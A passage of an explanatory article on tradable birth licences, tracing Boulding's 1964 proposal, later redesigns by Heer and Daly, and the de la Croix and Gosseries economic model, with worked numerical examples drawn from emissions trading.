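# Tradable licences to have children, from Boulding's 1964 proposal to licences for copying digital minds

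## How a tradable licence works and why one was proposed for births

A tradable birth licence is a right to have one child, or a fraction of that right, which people can buy and sell under a limit on total births. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed such licences in 1964, when many economists and biologists feared that the world's population was growing too fast. No state has adopted the scheme. Economists have since redesigned and modelled it, and philosophers have disputed whether anyone should be able to buy or sell permission to have a child.

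A similar question about numbers arises for digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware and whose interests might matter morally. A digital mind could be an AI system or an emulated human brain (a working simulation of one in software). Copying software takes little time or money, so one digital mind could become a great many. If each copy left others worse off, somebody would have to ask how many there should be and who may make them.

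### The parts of a scheme

Most practical experience with tradable licences comes from pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the components of such a scheme in *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, has all of them.

The regulator first sets a cap, the total amount of pollution the scheme allows, and in some programmes lowers it in phases. It then decides who receives the licences before any trading, a step called the initial allocation. It can auction the licences or give them away, either in equal shares or based on past pollution, so that the biggest polluters receive the most. Economists call this last rule grandfathering.

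The holders then trade their licences. In the Acid Rain Program, one licence covers one ton of sulphur dioxide in one year, and a plant may use it, sell it or save it for later. Finally, anyone who acts without a licence is penalised. At the end of each period, every plant must hold enough licences to cover its emissions. A plant that falls short gives up as many licences from a future period as it was missing, and pays a fine for each missing ton. The penalty is automatic, which is possible only because plants have to measure and report their emissions.

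Governments have used the same design to limit fish catches and, in the European Union, milk production. De la Croix and Gosseries (2006), in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, list other proposals that no government had adopted, including tradable quotas for inflation, budget deficits and the reception of asylum seekers. They count Boulding's proposal among the oldest of this kind. It came a quarter of a century before the 1990 American law that created the first large pollution market.

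### A worked example

Suppose a power station and a smelter each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a regulator wants to cut their combined emissions by 100 tonnes. Cutting a tonne costs the power station $10 and the smelter $50. If each must cut 50 tonnes, the power station pays $500 and the smelter $2,500, for a total of $3,000.

Now suppose the regulator issues 100 licences of one tonne each, gives 50 to each firm and allows them to trade. The smelter will pay up to $50 for a licence, because cutting a tonne itself would cost that much. The power station will sell one for anything above $10, its own cost of cutting a tonne. Suppose they settle on $30. The power station sells all 50 of its licences for $1,500 and cuts its whole 100 tonnes for $1,000. The smelter pays the $1,500 and cuts nothing. Emissions still fall by 100 tonnes, but the cuts cost $1,000 instead of $3,000, and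 each firm is $1,000 better off than under equal cuts. A different price between $10 and $50 would divide the $2,000 saving differently but would not change the total.

In practice, each extra tonne usually costs a firm more to remove than the last. The firms therefore stop trading when the next tonne would cost both the same to remove, before one firm does it all.

In this simple case, the initial allocation changes only who pays. If the regulator gives all 100 licences to the smelter, the firms never trade, and the power station cuts its 100 tonnes at its own expense. If the power station receives all 100, it sells them to the smelter for $3,000 and again cuts 100 tonnes. If the regulator auctions the licences, the money goes to the treasury. The cutting costs $1,000 in every case. So in theory, a regulator can choose an allocation it considers fair and leave efficiency to the market.

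### What the example assumes

The saving in the example depends on the gap between the two firms' costs, $10 and $50 a tonne. If both could cut for $30 a tonne, the total would be $3,000 with or without trade. *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies* (Newell and Stavins, 2000) uses such cost differences to give rules of thumb for estimating in advance whether a market is worthwhile. It cites a comparison of ten analyses of air pollution control in which conventional regulation cost between 1.1 and 22 times as much as the cheapest possible pattern of cuts. At the bottom of that range, a regulator might well decide that the expense of running a market and finding trading partners would cancel the saving.

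The example also assumes that a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. If the smelter is beside a town, the power station is in a desert, and trade moves all the cuts to the power station, total emissions fall as planned but the town's air is no cleaner. The EPA acknowledges that local pollution can remain a concern even when a region as a whole is under its cap. One remedy is to write licences for the pollution that reaches a particular place. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg discuss a proof by the economist Montgomery that a market in these licences reaches the least-cost result from any initial allocation, but they expect trading them to be expensive. Licences for emissions at the source are simpler to trade, but Montgomery's proof applies to them only under a very restrictive condition. The example can therefore separate fairness from efficiency so neatly partly because it is simple.

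Finally, someone has to catch breaches. If the smelter could emit 50 unlicensed tonnes unnoticed, it would buy no licences. The power station would then have no buyer, so it would keep its licences and cut only 50 tonnes, and the two firms would emit 150 tonnes under a cap of 100. A weak fine has the same effect. If the smelter expects to pay less than $10 for an unlicensed tonne, after allowing for its chance of escaping detection, no licence price would suit both firms.

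For births, what a person loses by not having a child corresponds to the cost of cutting a tonne, and it varies far more among people than that cost does among smelters. A limit of two children per couple leaves a couple who want four with two fewer than they want, and doesn't affect a couple who want none. If each couple instead receives two transferable licences, the couple who want none can sell theirs to the couple who want four. Both couples then have the family they want, and the total is still four births, the most the uniform limit would have allowed. This is a reason to prefer tradable licences to a fixed ration, but not a reason to limit births in the first place. Writers in the 1960s justified the limit itself by pointing to population growth and the burden they thought each birth placed on others.

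### Population growth around 1964

The world had about 2.6 billion people in 1950, and in the 1960s women had more than five children each on average, according to IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*. Annual growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent in 1968. A population growing at that rate doubles in 33 years.

American fertility was lower but had risen sharply since the Depression. *Issues in the Economics of a Population Policy for the United States* (Cain, 1971) reports that women born between 1906 and 1910 had 2.27 children on average, the lowest figure in the country's history up to then. Demographers projected 3.36, the highest figure of the century, for women born between 1926 and 1930, who were in their mid-thirties when Boulding published his proposal.

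The benchmark for such numbers is replacement fertility, the number of births per woman at which each generation just replaces itself. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put it at 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. A country with many young people keeps growing for decades after its fertility falls to 2.1, because so many future parents are already alive.

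Public alarm was far greater than these figures warranted. An article in American Heritage noted that the United States had passed 200 million people in 1967 and warned of 400 million within seventy years, though it conceded that the country's fertility was at its lowest since the 1930s. *The Population Bomb*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller, predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur. Boulding wrote earlier and in more measured terms, but in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, the book that contains his licence proposal, he named population as one of three traps, with war and entropy, that might bring irretrievable disaster.

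### What a birth costs other people

Population growth alone does not justify a limit on births. If parents bore the whole cost of their children, a large population would only mean that many people wanted children and paid for them. The economic argument for a limit depends on externalities, which are costs or benefits of an act that fall on people who did not choose it, such as the smoke that a factory sends over its neighbours' washing. Someone who escapes part of the cost of an act will tend to do too much of it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a popular version of this argument about births in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin thought that parents were in the same position as herders who share a pasture. Each herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain but bears only a share of the damage, so together the herders ruin the pasture.

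In *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth*, Enke (1966) estimated what an infant ultimately costs society in a poor country, using the example of one with an income of $100 a head. A child consumes for fifteen years before producing much. Enke valued that consumption at $280 at the time of birth, discounting future sums at 15 per cent a year. The same person would produce a surplus of $840 as an adult, but this was so far in the future that its discounted value was only $17. Preventing the birth was therefore worth $263, or about 2.6 times a year's income per head.

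He also compared two ways of spending $5 million over ten years in a country of five million people. Investing the money in factories at a return of 15 per cent would raise national output by 0.15 per cent. Spending it on contraception at a dollar per participant per year would lower the population by 15 per cent. Since income per head is output divided by population, Enke concluded that birth control was about a hundred times as effective at raising it.

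These sums leave out the value of children to their parents, as Livingstone (1975) pointed out in *What Do Economists Really Know About Population?* and Enke himself later admitted. If a farming family that feeds itself chooses to have a third child, each member eats a little less and average income falls, but the family has what it wanted and nobody outside it has lost anything. Enke's method still counts this as a loss. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At a low enough rate, the surplus the child will produce as an adult outweighs what the child consumes while growing up, and the birth becomes a gain to society. Lam (2012), in *Perspective Paper on “Population Growth” for Copenhagen Consensus 2012*, was still "quite skeptical" of the very high returns that another economist had claimed for averting births.

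Most of the cost Enke measured, then, falls on families themselves. Public spending comes closer to a true externality. *Some Economic Benefits of Birth Prevention* put the taxpayer's saving from one prevented birth at $3,187 over 25 years, discounted at 5 per cent, without counting the taxes the child would have paid as an adult. Cain estimated that an American child cost its parents about $31,000, more than half of it in the mother's time. The two estimates use different discount rates and can be compared only roughly, but they suggest that American parents already bore most of the cost.

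Cain accepted that parents should answer for the external costs of their children as well as the private ones, but he found few of the external costs urgent. He argued that crowding in the cities came mainly from where people lived, and that pollution had specific sources that a government could tackle more cheaply than by reducing the number of people. To those who claimed that more people would bring an external benefit by having more ideas, he replied that a government that wants ideas should pay for research. He concluded that the externalities of population growth were "all negative but, for the near future, all minor". He expected congestion to become serious in the long run, but admitted that he had no evidence for this.

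That seems about right for the United States at the time. The evidence supported asking parents to bear somewhat more of the cost of their children. Justifying a binding limit on births also required a belief about how bad crowding would become after several more decades of growth, which nobody had measured.

Not all economists who wanted fewer births wanted a cap. Enke proposed bonuses. In his example of a country with an average income of $100 a year, the government could pay a woman $30 a year for as long as she did not become pregnant. Cain thought that subsidies for birth control, and possibly smaller tax deductions for children, would be justified at some point. Such measures change the cost of having a child but leave the total number of births to parents' decisions. Under a licence scheme, the state fixes the total and the price of a licence adjusts to it. This suited Boulding, who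 thought the danger lay in the total itself. By making the licences transferable, he hoped to hold the total down without giving every family the same ration.

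## Boulding's proposal of 1964 and its redesigns up to 1993

Boulding set out his scheme in a short passage of *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, which de la Croix and Gosseries reprint. He wrote that the idea seemed so far-fetched that it created only amusement, but that he proposed it "in all seriousness". He thought marketable licences were the only system that could hold population down with the least social control and the most individual liberty. If people found the scheme absurd, he blamed its unfamiliarity and their unwillingness to face what was perhaps their most serious long-run problem.

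### Units, buyers and sellers

Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, "or whatever number would ensure a reproductive rate of one", meaning replacement fertility. Boulding gave 2.2 only as an example, and it is slightly above replacement. With replacement fertility at 2.1, women who used every licence would make each generation about 5 per cent larger than the last.

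Boulding's plan allotted each girl 2.2 children, so he divided the licence into tenths to make the fraction usable and called the unit a deci-child. A girl would start with 22 units. Any woman who held ten, whether from her own certificate or by "purchase, inheritance, or gift", could have one legal child. With 22 units, a woman could have two children and sell the two units left over, or buy eight more and have a third child.

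Dividing licences into tenths of a child lets the state set an average of 2.2 children per woman and later change it to 2.1 or 2.0. A ration of whole children has to be two or three, and neither is close to replacement once some women have fewer than the ration allows.

Boulding expected the buyers to be "the rich and the philoprogenitive" (people fond of having children) and the sellers to be the poor, nuns and maiden aunts. He concluded that trade would slowly equalise incomes, since the rich would have many children and become poor while the poor would have few and become rich. De la Croix and Gosseries later tested this claim in a model.

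Boulding thought the scheme could leave men out, because only women's fertility matters for the total. In case society preferred to include them, he described a variant in which every boy and girl receives eleven or twelve units, at birth or at maturity, and a woman acquires the rest through marriage. Eleven units each would give a couple 22, as before, while twelve each would give them 24, enough for 2.4 children, which is well above replacement. He did not explain the range, but he may have wanted a margin for unused units.

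The variant matters most to people who do not marry. A single woman with 22 units can have two children without buying more, but with 11 she can have only one and needs nine more units for a second. The variant also gives a single man units to sell.

### A market of 1,000 women

Suppose 1,000 women receive 22 units each. Together they hold 22,000 units, enough for 2,200 births. If licences cost nothing, 300 of the women would have one child, 400 would have two and 300 would have four. Those 2,300 births would require 23,000 units.

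| Children wanted | Women | Units each woman holds | Units each woman needs | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 22 | 10 | 3,600 spare |
| Two | 400 | 22 | 20 | 800 spare |
| Four | 300 | 22 | 40 | 5,400 short |

The women who want four children need 5,400 more units, but the others have only 4,400 to spare. The price therefore rises until the women together give up 100 births.

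Whose births those are depends on how much money each child is worth to its mother. Suppose the 300 women who want four children value the fourth at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $3,000, and every other birth is worth more than $3,000 to the mother. When ten units cost $1,000, the 100 women who value a fourth child at less than that settle for three, and each buys eight units for $800. The other 200 have four children, and each buys 18 units for $1,800. Together the 300 women buy exactly 4,400 units. A woman with one child makes $1,200 from selling units, and a woman with two makes $200.

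The price also affects women who never buy a unit. A woman who uses ten units for her second child gives up the $1,000 she could have sold them for. If some women had valued a second child at less than $1,000, they would have stopped at one and sold the units, and more of the women who wanted a fourth child would have had one.

Under a fixed ration of two children per woman, the same women would have only 1,700 births, 500 below the cap of 2,200. Those who wanted four children would together have 600 fewer than they wanted, compared with 100 fewer under trade.

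In the example, buyers pay sellers $440,000 only because the cap is lower than the number of children the women want. Economists call income of this kind a scarcity rent. If the 300 women wanted three children instead of four, all 1,000 women together would want 2,000 births, 2,000 units would go unsold, and the price would fall to zero. Boulding thought this was perhaps the ideal situation, because people who wanted children would have them at no extra cost. But when the price is zero, the cap prevents no births and trade moves no money from rich to poor, so the scheme cannot be free for parents and reduce inequality at the same time.

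In the United States in 1964, the price of a licence would probably have been well above zero. Demographers projected that women born in the late 1920s would have 3.36 births each, about a third of which they would have had to give up if a scheme had covered them from the start. Even the least fertile generation on record had slightly more than 2.2 children each. But by early 1970 the American birth rate had fallen in twelve years from one of the highest on record to the lowest, according to Resources' *Room for How Many More*. Annual births also fall when women postpone having children, so the drop did not show how many they would eventually have. If it reflected a wish for smaller families, however, the price of a licence would have fallen too.

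If the price became very high, Boulding would have added grants to help the "deserving but impecunious" have children, and taxes to curb "the desires of the less deserving". He did not say who would decide who was deserving. Grants would not create more licences either. Suppose the state buys ten units each for 50 of the 100 women who had settled for three children. They can now have a fourth, so 50 other women must each have one child fewer, and the price of ten units rises from $1,000 to $1,500. There are still 2,200 births, but the state has partly chosen who has them. A scheme that needed many such grants would lose much of the individual liberty that Boulding gave as his reason for using a market.

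### Licences among the proposals of the 1960s

Family planning services help people have the number of children they want. Resources reported in 1969 that the American debate was shifting to what should happen if that number was still too high for society. In the market of 1,000 women, perfect contraception would prevent every unwanted birth but still leave 2,300 wanted ones.

*Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (Jaffe, 1969) tabulated proposals for reducing American fertility, including later marriage, tax changes, encouraging women to work and putting fertility control agents in the water supply. Berelson was president of the Population Council, which studies population and family planning. Earlier that year he had published his own review of the field, "Beyond Family Planning".

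Berelson described the many proposals for fertility control and appraised them against several criteria. He concluded that people's view of the consequences of continued population growth would determine whether a measure was scientifically available, politically acceptable, administratively feasible, economically justifiable and morally tolerated. According to the summary in Resources, family planning rated high on all his criteria. The summary gives no separate rating for marketable licences.

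Judged by those five tests, Boulding's licences look easy to administer but very hard to enforce. Issuing certificates and recording sales needs no new science. But officials would have to respond when a woman with fewer than ten units became pregnant, and Boulding, who wrote of a "legal child", did not say what would happen to an illegal one. The physicist William Shockley proposed that every girl receive a long-lasting contraceptive implant, which a public health doctor would remove only when a couple presented a certificate. The Spectator's *Born to rule* quoted this proposal from The Times and then mocked it in verse. Shockley's rule might be effective, but it would give up most of the liberty that Boulding hoped to preserve.

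### Heer's amendments of 1975

The demographer David Heer returned to the proposal in 1975. *An Old Solution to a Growing Problem?* (Abegão 2020), which argues for birth licences, credits him with discussing it in more depth and detail than anyone had before. Heer accepted the basic design but pointed out that it did not guarantee zero population growth, which many of its supporters wanted. De la Croix and Gosseries quote him as saying that the scheme "guarantees only that fertility will vary narrowly around replacement level".

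A population stops growing when births plus immigration equal deaths plus emigration. Boulding's licences control only the number of births per woman, so the population of a country with many young people would keep growing for decades under the licences.

For example, suppose that everyone has children at about 30 and dies at 90. A country has 1,000 people under 30, 800 aged 30 to 59, and 600 aged 60 to 89, or 2,400 in all. It introduces licences that allow exactly two children per woman, which is replacement fertility when nobody dies young. Over the next thirty years, the 1,000 young people have 1,000 children and the 600 oldest people die, so the population rises to 2,800. After another thirty years it stops growing at 3,000, a quarter more than when the scheme began, even though the scheme worked perfectly.

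Heer suggested that the government should be able to buy licences, both to reduce the total when deaths or migration made this necessary and to offset unlicensed births. Pollution markets already allow something similar, since environmental groups can buy permits to keep polluters from using them. Such purchases are needed more with births because a woman holds her licence for life. A regulator can issue fewer pollution permits next year. If a state gives smaller certificates to the next group of girls, it may wait a decade or more to see much effect on births, whereas purchases affect women who already hold licences.

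They also cost money. In the market of 1,000 women, suppose the state buys 1,000 units to reduce births from 2,200 to 2,100. The women must now give up 200 births rather than 100, so the price of ten units doubles to $2,000. The state pays $200,000. A woman with one child now makes $2,400 by selling her spare units, and a woman with four children pays $3,600 for the extra units she needs. Smaller certificates would have saved the taxpayer this expense, but the women would not have been paid for the units they lost.

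If the state stopped population growth immediately in the country of 2,400 people, it could allow only 600 births in the first thirty years, one for each death. The 500 women of the young generation hold licences for 1,000 births, so the state would have to buy two-fifths of them, leaving an average of 1.2 children per woman. Over the following thirty years, 800 people would die, but only 300 women would be having children. They would need 2.7 children each to keep the population constant, so the state would have to put licences back on the market. It could avoid these swings by letting the population grow for a while and settle at a higher level. Heer's purchases would let the state take either course, but the choice between them is political and cannot be settled by the price of licences.

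In 1998, Fung proposed tying licences directly to deaths. As Abegão describes the plan, each death would release a certain number of birth quotas, which the dead person's relatives could use or sell within about a year. A one-for-one rule of this kind would stop growth from births at once but also produce the swings in family size just described. Fung conceded that families might also pressure the hopelessly ill, or even healthy old people, to die sooner.

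### Paying women to wait

Heer also wanted to raise the age at which women have children. Under his scheme, people could lend their units to the government until age 35 and earn interest on them.

Later births make a population smaller even if women have the same number of children, because fewer generations are alive at once. Suppose each generation numbers three million and everyone lives to 75. If women have their children at 25, three generations overlap and the population is nine million. If they wait until 30, two and a half generations overlap and the population eventually settles at 7.5 million. Some women who wait will also no longer be able to have all the children they wanted, which lowers the number of births.

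At $100 a unit, a certificate for 22 units is worth $2,200. If the government paid 5 per cent a year, a woman who lent all her units would receive $110 a year. To have a child at 25, she would have to take back ten units and lose $50 a year in interest until she was 35, or $500 in all. That is half the market price of the ten units, so the loss might well persuade some women to wait. But interest set as a share of the market price would shrink as the price fell, and at Boulding's ideal price of zero the government would pay no interest.

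Heer also proposed delaying births by setting a minimum age. The state would issue licences only at 18, and nobody younger could buy units or receive them as a gift, so every birth to a girl under 18 would be unlicensed. A state could use the age limit and the interest payments together.

### When a child dies, and who holds the licence

A mother whose child dies has already used ten units. Without a special rule, she would have to buy ten more to have another child, and poor families, who lose children more often, would pay most. Heer proposed that if the child died before turning 18, the state should give the mother enough units to have another, but none if the child died later. The cut-off matches his minimum age for receiving a licence, so anyone who dies after it has already had one to use, sell or give away.

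Heer considered giving licences only to men, and thought this might bring "a considerable reduction in the incidence of illegitimate births". De la Croix and Gosseries find his reasons unclear. Perhaps he assumed that few men would give their units to an unmarried woman, who would have none of her own. Boulding's main version gave the licences to women, as did a scheme the economist James Tobin discussed separately in 1970. One reason to give them to women is to compensate them for discrimination elsewhere.

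According to de la Croix and Gosseries, none of these writers examined what would happen to jointly held licences after a divorce, or whether giving licences to only one sex would discriminate by sexual orientation. It would, because on Boulding's figures two women living together would have 44 units and two men would have none. If each person received eleven units, both couples would have 22, and after a divorce each partner could take back the unused units they had brought.

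### Daly's versions, 1974 to 1993

In *The Economics of the Steady State*, the economist Herman Daly (1974) included birth licences in a plan for an economy in which both the population and the stock of physical goods stay constant. He wanted to maintain both with as little throughput as possible, meaning the flow of materials and energy that begins with extraction and ends as waste. He proposed three institutions to achieve this. Boulding's licences would control births, auctioned quotas would limit the extraction of basic resources, and a minimum income, with ceilings on income and wealth, would limit inequality.

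Daly preferred quotas to taxes because he distinguished scarcity of a particular resource from scarcity of resources in general. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers turn to aluminium. But he argued that nothing can replace energy and materials in general, so higher prices can change what an economy uses without reducing the total enough. He therefore wanted society to set the totals on ecological and ethical grounds and let the market divide them. This is a stronger case for a cap than one based on the external costs of each birth, but it depends on his view that the economy was approaching a physical limit. If technology could keep stretching resources further, a tax on the damage might be enough.

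Daly also wanted controls that a state could tighten gradually, starting from existing conditions. Birth quotas suited this because a state could start with a generous number of units and lower it step by step. Heer's objection applies especially to Daly's plan, which required the population itself to be constant. With licences at replacement level, the population would become constant only after decades of further growth, unless the state issued fewer licences for a time.

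In 1974 Daly claimed that the licences would make income per head more equal. But he acknowledged that the whole plan was speculative, that few economists had criticised it, and that it might "contain terrible mistakes", so he did not think it belonged on the political agenda that year.

By 1992, Daly had turned the argument for quotas into a fixed order of decisions, which Abegão summarises. A society first chooses the scale, the total that nature can support. It then decides how to distribute the rights fairly. Trade comes last and allocates the rights to the people who will pay most. Daly compared the total to the Plimsoll line, the mark on a ship's hull that shows how much weight it can safely carry. Trade cannot determine how many children there should be, just as balancing the cargo cannot stop an overloaded ship from sinking.

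Daly considered two ways to distribute the licences. The state could share them out equally, or it could treat them as public property and sell them. In the market of 1,000 women, an auction at the same price of $1,000 for ten units would raise $2.2 million for the treasury. A woman with two children would pay $2,000, instead of making $200 as she did under equal shares. Births would still total 2,200, but different women might have them, because a poor woman might no longer be able to afford a second child.

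In a 1993 version that de la Croix and Gosseries quote, Daly proposed that girls receive their certificates at birth and that these could be bequeathed. If a girl died before having a child, her certificate would pass to someone else, such as her parents, who could use it to have another child or sell it. Boulding had already allowed women to inherit units, but in his main version a girl received her certificate only as she approached maturity. If she died before then, her parents would have had no certificate to inherit.

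Daly's rule deals with child deaths without the special grant that Heer needed, but it compensates parents unevenly. On Boulding's figures, parents who lost a daughter would inherit 22 units, enough for two more children, while parents who lost a son would inherit none. De la Croix and Gosseries point out that granting licences to boys as well would cover both cases. If each child received eleven units, parents who lost a child of either sex would inherit enough for one more birth.

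Granting licences at birth also changes how many the state should issue. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 205 births are needed to replace 100 girls. If no licence is lost when a girl dies, 2.05 children per certificate will keep births constant from one generation to the next. Under Boulding's main version, girls who die young never receive a certificate, so the survivors need slightly more each, about 2.1 where few girls die. If a state adopted Daly's rule but kept Boulding's 2.2, births would grow by about 7 per cent a generation if people used every licence.

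## The economic model of de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006-2009

Boulding and Daly both claimed that trade in birth licences would make incomes more equal, but neither worked out who would buy and who would sell at a given price. The economist David de la Croix and the philosopher Axel Gosseries did so with a mathematical model, in a 2006 discussion paper and a 2009 article. They found that the poor sell licences to the rich when the price is high, as Boulding expected, but buy them from the rich when the price is low, which widens the income gap.

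De la Croix and Gosseries take the government's target for the number of births as given and study the effects of using a market to meet it.

### What parents choose

The model has two kinds of parents, unskilled and skilled, who differ in the wage w that they would earn if they worked all the time. Each parent chooses an amount of consumption c, a number of children n and an amount e to spend on each child's education. Parents pick the combination that gives the highest value of

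ln c + γ ln(n π(e)).

The logarithm, ln, means that each extra unit of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before. The number γ is the weight that parents give to children compared with their own consumption. The last part, π(e), is the chance that a child becomes skilled:

π(e) = τ(θ + e)^η.

Here θ is the education a child receives free, and η, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly education raises the chance of becoming skilled. The constant τ is larger for the children of skilled parents. It multiplies a child's chance by the same amount whatever the parents do, so it does not affect the parents' choices.

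Each child takes a fraction φ of a parent's working time. If φ is 4 per cent, a child costs $400 a year in lost earnings to a parent who could earn $10,000, and $2,000 to one who could earn $50,000. The price of education is the same whatever the parent earns. Skilled parents therefore tend to have fewer children and spend more on each, a pattern economists call the quantity-quality trade-off.

### Licences, exemptions and a single price

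At adulthood each parent receives ν birth licences, which de la Croix and Gosseries call procreation allowances, and gives one back at each birth. Parents can buy and sell licences at any time at price g. Both n and ν count children per person, so a target of ν = 1 means two children per woman.

For countries with too few births, de la Croix and Gosseries add a second instrument, the procreation exemption. A parent receives one exemption for each child above the target. At the usual age of menopause, anyone with fewer children than the target must buy exemptions at a price q and hand in one for each missing child. If the target were two children per woman, a mother of three would have one exemption to sell and a childless woman would have to buy two. This resembles a tax on small families that pays for a subsidy to large ones, except that the market sets the rate.

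A woman who cannot have children would also owe exemptions. De la Croix and Gosseries leave infertility out of the model and suggest that insurance could cover it. They also require that a poor household that wants no children be able to afford to have none, which limits how high the price of exemptions can go.

Exemptions alone could not hit a target exactly, because only biology limits how many of them parents can earn. The state therefore runs both instruments together. An extra birth uses up a licence worth g and brings a benefit worth q, so parents care only about the difference, p = g − q. This net price is positive when the state holds births down and negative when it promotes them. A parent's consumption is then

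c = w(1 − φn) − ne + p(ν − n).

The first term is earnings after time spent on children, the second is the cost of their education, and the third is what the parent gains or loses by trading. A tax of p on each child, with the revenue shared equally among adults, would leave parents with the same budget, but it would not set the number of births.

Fertility falls as the price p rises. Under a fairly weak technical condition, this guarantees that for each biologically possible target, exactly one price brings average fertility to that level.

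### How the price changes who has more children

Another child costs a parent φw in lost earnings, e in education and p for the licence. At the best choice, the satisfaction from a little more of n just equals the satisfaction lost by paying for it:

γ/n = (φw + e + p)/c.

Spending one more dollar on the education of each of n children costs n dollars, so the corresponding condition for education is

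γη/(θ + e) = n/c.

Dividing the second condition by the first gives θ + e = η(φw + e + p), and therefore

e = (η(φw + p) − θ)/(1 − η).

If this value of e is negative, parents rely only on free education and buy none. Otherwise, the full cost of a child, φw + e + p, equals (φw + p − θ)/(1 − η).

The first condition also means that parents spend γ dollars on children for every dollar they spend on themselves. Their total resources are w + pν, their full-time earnings plus the value of their free licences, and a share γ/(1 + γ) of this goes to children. Dividing that amount by the full cost of a child gives the number of children:

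n = γ(1 − η)(w + pν) / ((1 + γ)(φw + p − θ)).

The wage appears twice in this formula. On the top, it makes parents richer and able to afford more children. On the bottom, it makes each child cost more in lost earnings. To see which matters more, differentiate n with respect to w. The result has the same sign as

(φw + p − θ) − φ(w + pν) = p(1 − φν) − θ.

Richer parents have fewer children when p is below θ/(1 − φν) and more when p is above it. At the threshold, the wage cancels out and all parents who pay for education have the same number of children, γ(1 − η)/((1 + γ)φ).

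The reversal happens because a licence costs everyone the same amount. It adds little to the cost of a child for a highly paid parent, who already gives up a lot of earnings, but it may raise that cost by half for a poor one. Free education has the opposite effect because it is worth most to parents who would buy little themselves, and so encourages them to have more children. Without free education, θ would be zero and any positive licence price would leave the rich with more children than the poor.

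The fertility of parents too poor to buy any education follows a slightly different formula, n = γ(w + pν)/((1 + γ)(φw + p)). Its derivative with respect to income w has the sign of p(1 − φν), so fertility in this group rises with income whenever the price p is positive. De la Croix and Gosseries state that it falls, which is true only when p is negative. The slip affects comparisons among the very poorest but doesn't change the threshold for everyone else.

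### Boulding's claim about equality

Every parent starts with ν licences, and the market brings average fertility to exactly ν. If poor parents have more children than rich ones, they have more than ν and must buy licences from the rich, which widens the income gap. If rich parents have more, they buy licences from the poor and the gap narrows. The effect of trade on the gap therefore depends on the sign of the slope in the last section.

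Boulding's prediction holds if licences are expensive enough. He wrote as if the rich would naturally be the buyers, but this is not true in general. Nor is the opposite assumption, that trade always favours the rich, which de la Croix and Gosseries point out was also widespread and implicit in Tobin's discussion.

Boulding and Daly expected the rich to have more children and so become poorer, but de la Croix and Gosseries saw no clear reason why a licence scheme would lead the rich to have more. In their model, rich parents have fewer children as the price rises, like everyone else. They end up with more children than the poor only because the poor cut back further.

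A cap has to be very strict for this to happen. At the threshold price, everyone has γ(1 − η)/((1 + γ)φ) children, which is also the number that extremely rich parents would have without a cap. If all parents pay for some education, trade therefore benefits the poor only when the cap is lower than the number of children even the richest would freely choose. Under a looser cap, rich parents have spare licences and sell them to the poor.

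Daly planned to begin with a generous number of licences and reduce it step by step, so in the early years trade would move money from the poor to the rich. De la Croix and Gosseries expected real schemes to have the same problem, since moderate reforms are politically easier than radical ones. Exemptions avoid this problem because poor parents exceed the target, earn exemptions and sell them to the rich, whatever the price.

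### The cap and the income gap

A limit on births changes incomes even if nobody can trade licences, because parents with fewer children have more time to work. Suppose skilled parents could earn $50,000 a year and unskilled parents $10,000, each child takes 5 per cent of a parent's time, and the groups are equally large. Without a limit, skilled parents have two children and earn $45,000, while unskilled parents have four and earn $8,000, a gap of $37,000. The government then limits parents to two children each.

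If both groups had started with the average of three children, each parent would have gained 5 per cent of full-time earnings. That is $2,500 for the skilled and $500 for the unskilled, so the gap would have widened by $2,000. De la Croix and Gosseries call this the differential productivity effect. It widens the gap whenever a cap reduces average fertility, because skilled parents earn more per hour.

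In fact the skilled parents already had only two children and gain nothing, while the unskilled parents give up two and gain $1,000. This makes the gap $3,000 narrower than if everyone had started with three children. That reduction is the differential fertility effect. Together, the two effects reduce the gap by $1,000, to $36,000. If skilled parents had almost as many children as unskilled ones, the first effect would be larger than the second and the gap would grow.

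Trade adds a third effect, the tradability effect. If unskilled parents have n_A children and skilled parents n_B, payments for licences change the gap by p(n_A − n_B). With a positive price, the gap widens when the unskilled have more children and narrows when the skilled do. (In one sentence of the 2006 paper the signs are reversed, but the formula and the proof are consistent with this.)

The tradability effect includes only the payments for licences. Trade also changes how many children each group has, and so how much each group works. In the example, if trade led the unskilled to have three children and the skilled to have one, the unskilled would earn $500 less than under the fixed limit and the skilled would earn $2,500 more. De la Croix and Gosseries include this $3,000 widening of the income gap in the differential fertility effect, so the tradability effect is only part of the difference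 that trade makes to the gap. An unskilled parent who buys a licence would rather have the child than the money, so a wider income gap does not mean that trade has made that parent worse off than a fixed limit would.

### What happens to education

Education spending per child, e, rises with p. A cap makes each child more expensive, so parents have fewer and spend more on educating each one. A pronatalist policy makes p negative, so parents have more children, work less and spend less on educating each one.

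Exemptions would therefore make parents' incomes more equal but leave their children less educated, and on average poorer, than they would otherwise be. De la Croix and Gosseries thought that the worst-off people might end up worse off than without the policy. They did not consider this a reason to reject exemptions, and proposed combining them with education subsidies or public schooling.

In de la Croix and Gosseries's model, public schooling helps children whose parents buy no education but does little for other children. If free schooling increases by one dollar at a given licence price, parents who pay for education reduce their own spending by 1/(1 − η) dollars, which is more than one, because they also have more children. Once the price of exemptions has adjusted to bring births back to the target, these parents' children get roughly the same total education as before. A subsidy for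 each dollar that parents spend looks more promising.

### A market among 158 countries

To put numbers on these effects, de la Croix and Gosseries imagined a world market in which countries, rather than households, trade licences, with each country receiving licences for its population. They estimated the model on 158 countries, using averages for 1998 to 2002, and treated each country as a single household with its own wage. They measured fertility as half the number of births per woman, minus infant deaths. Incomes are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

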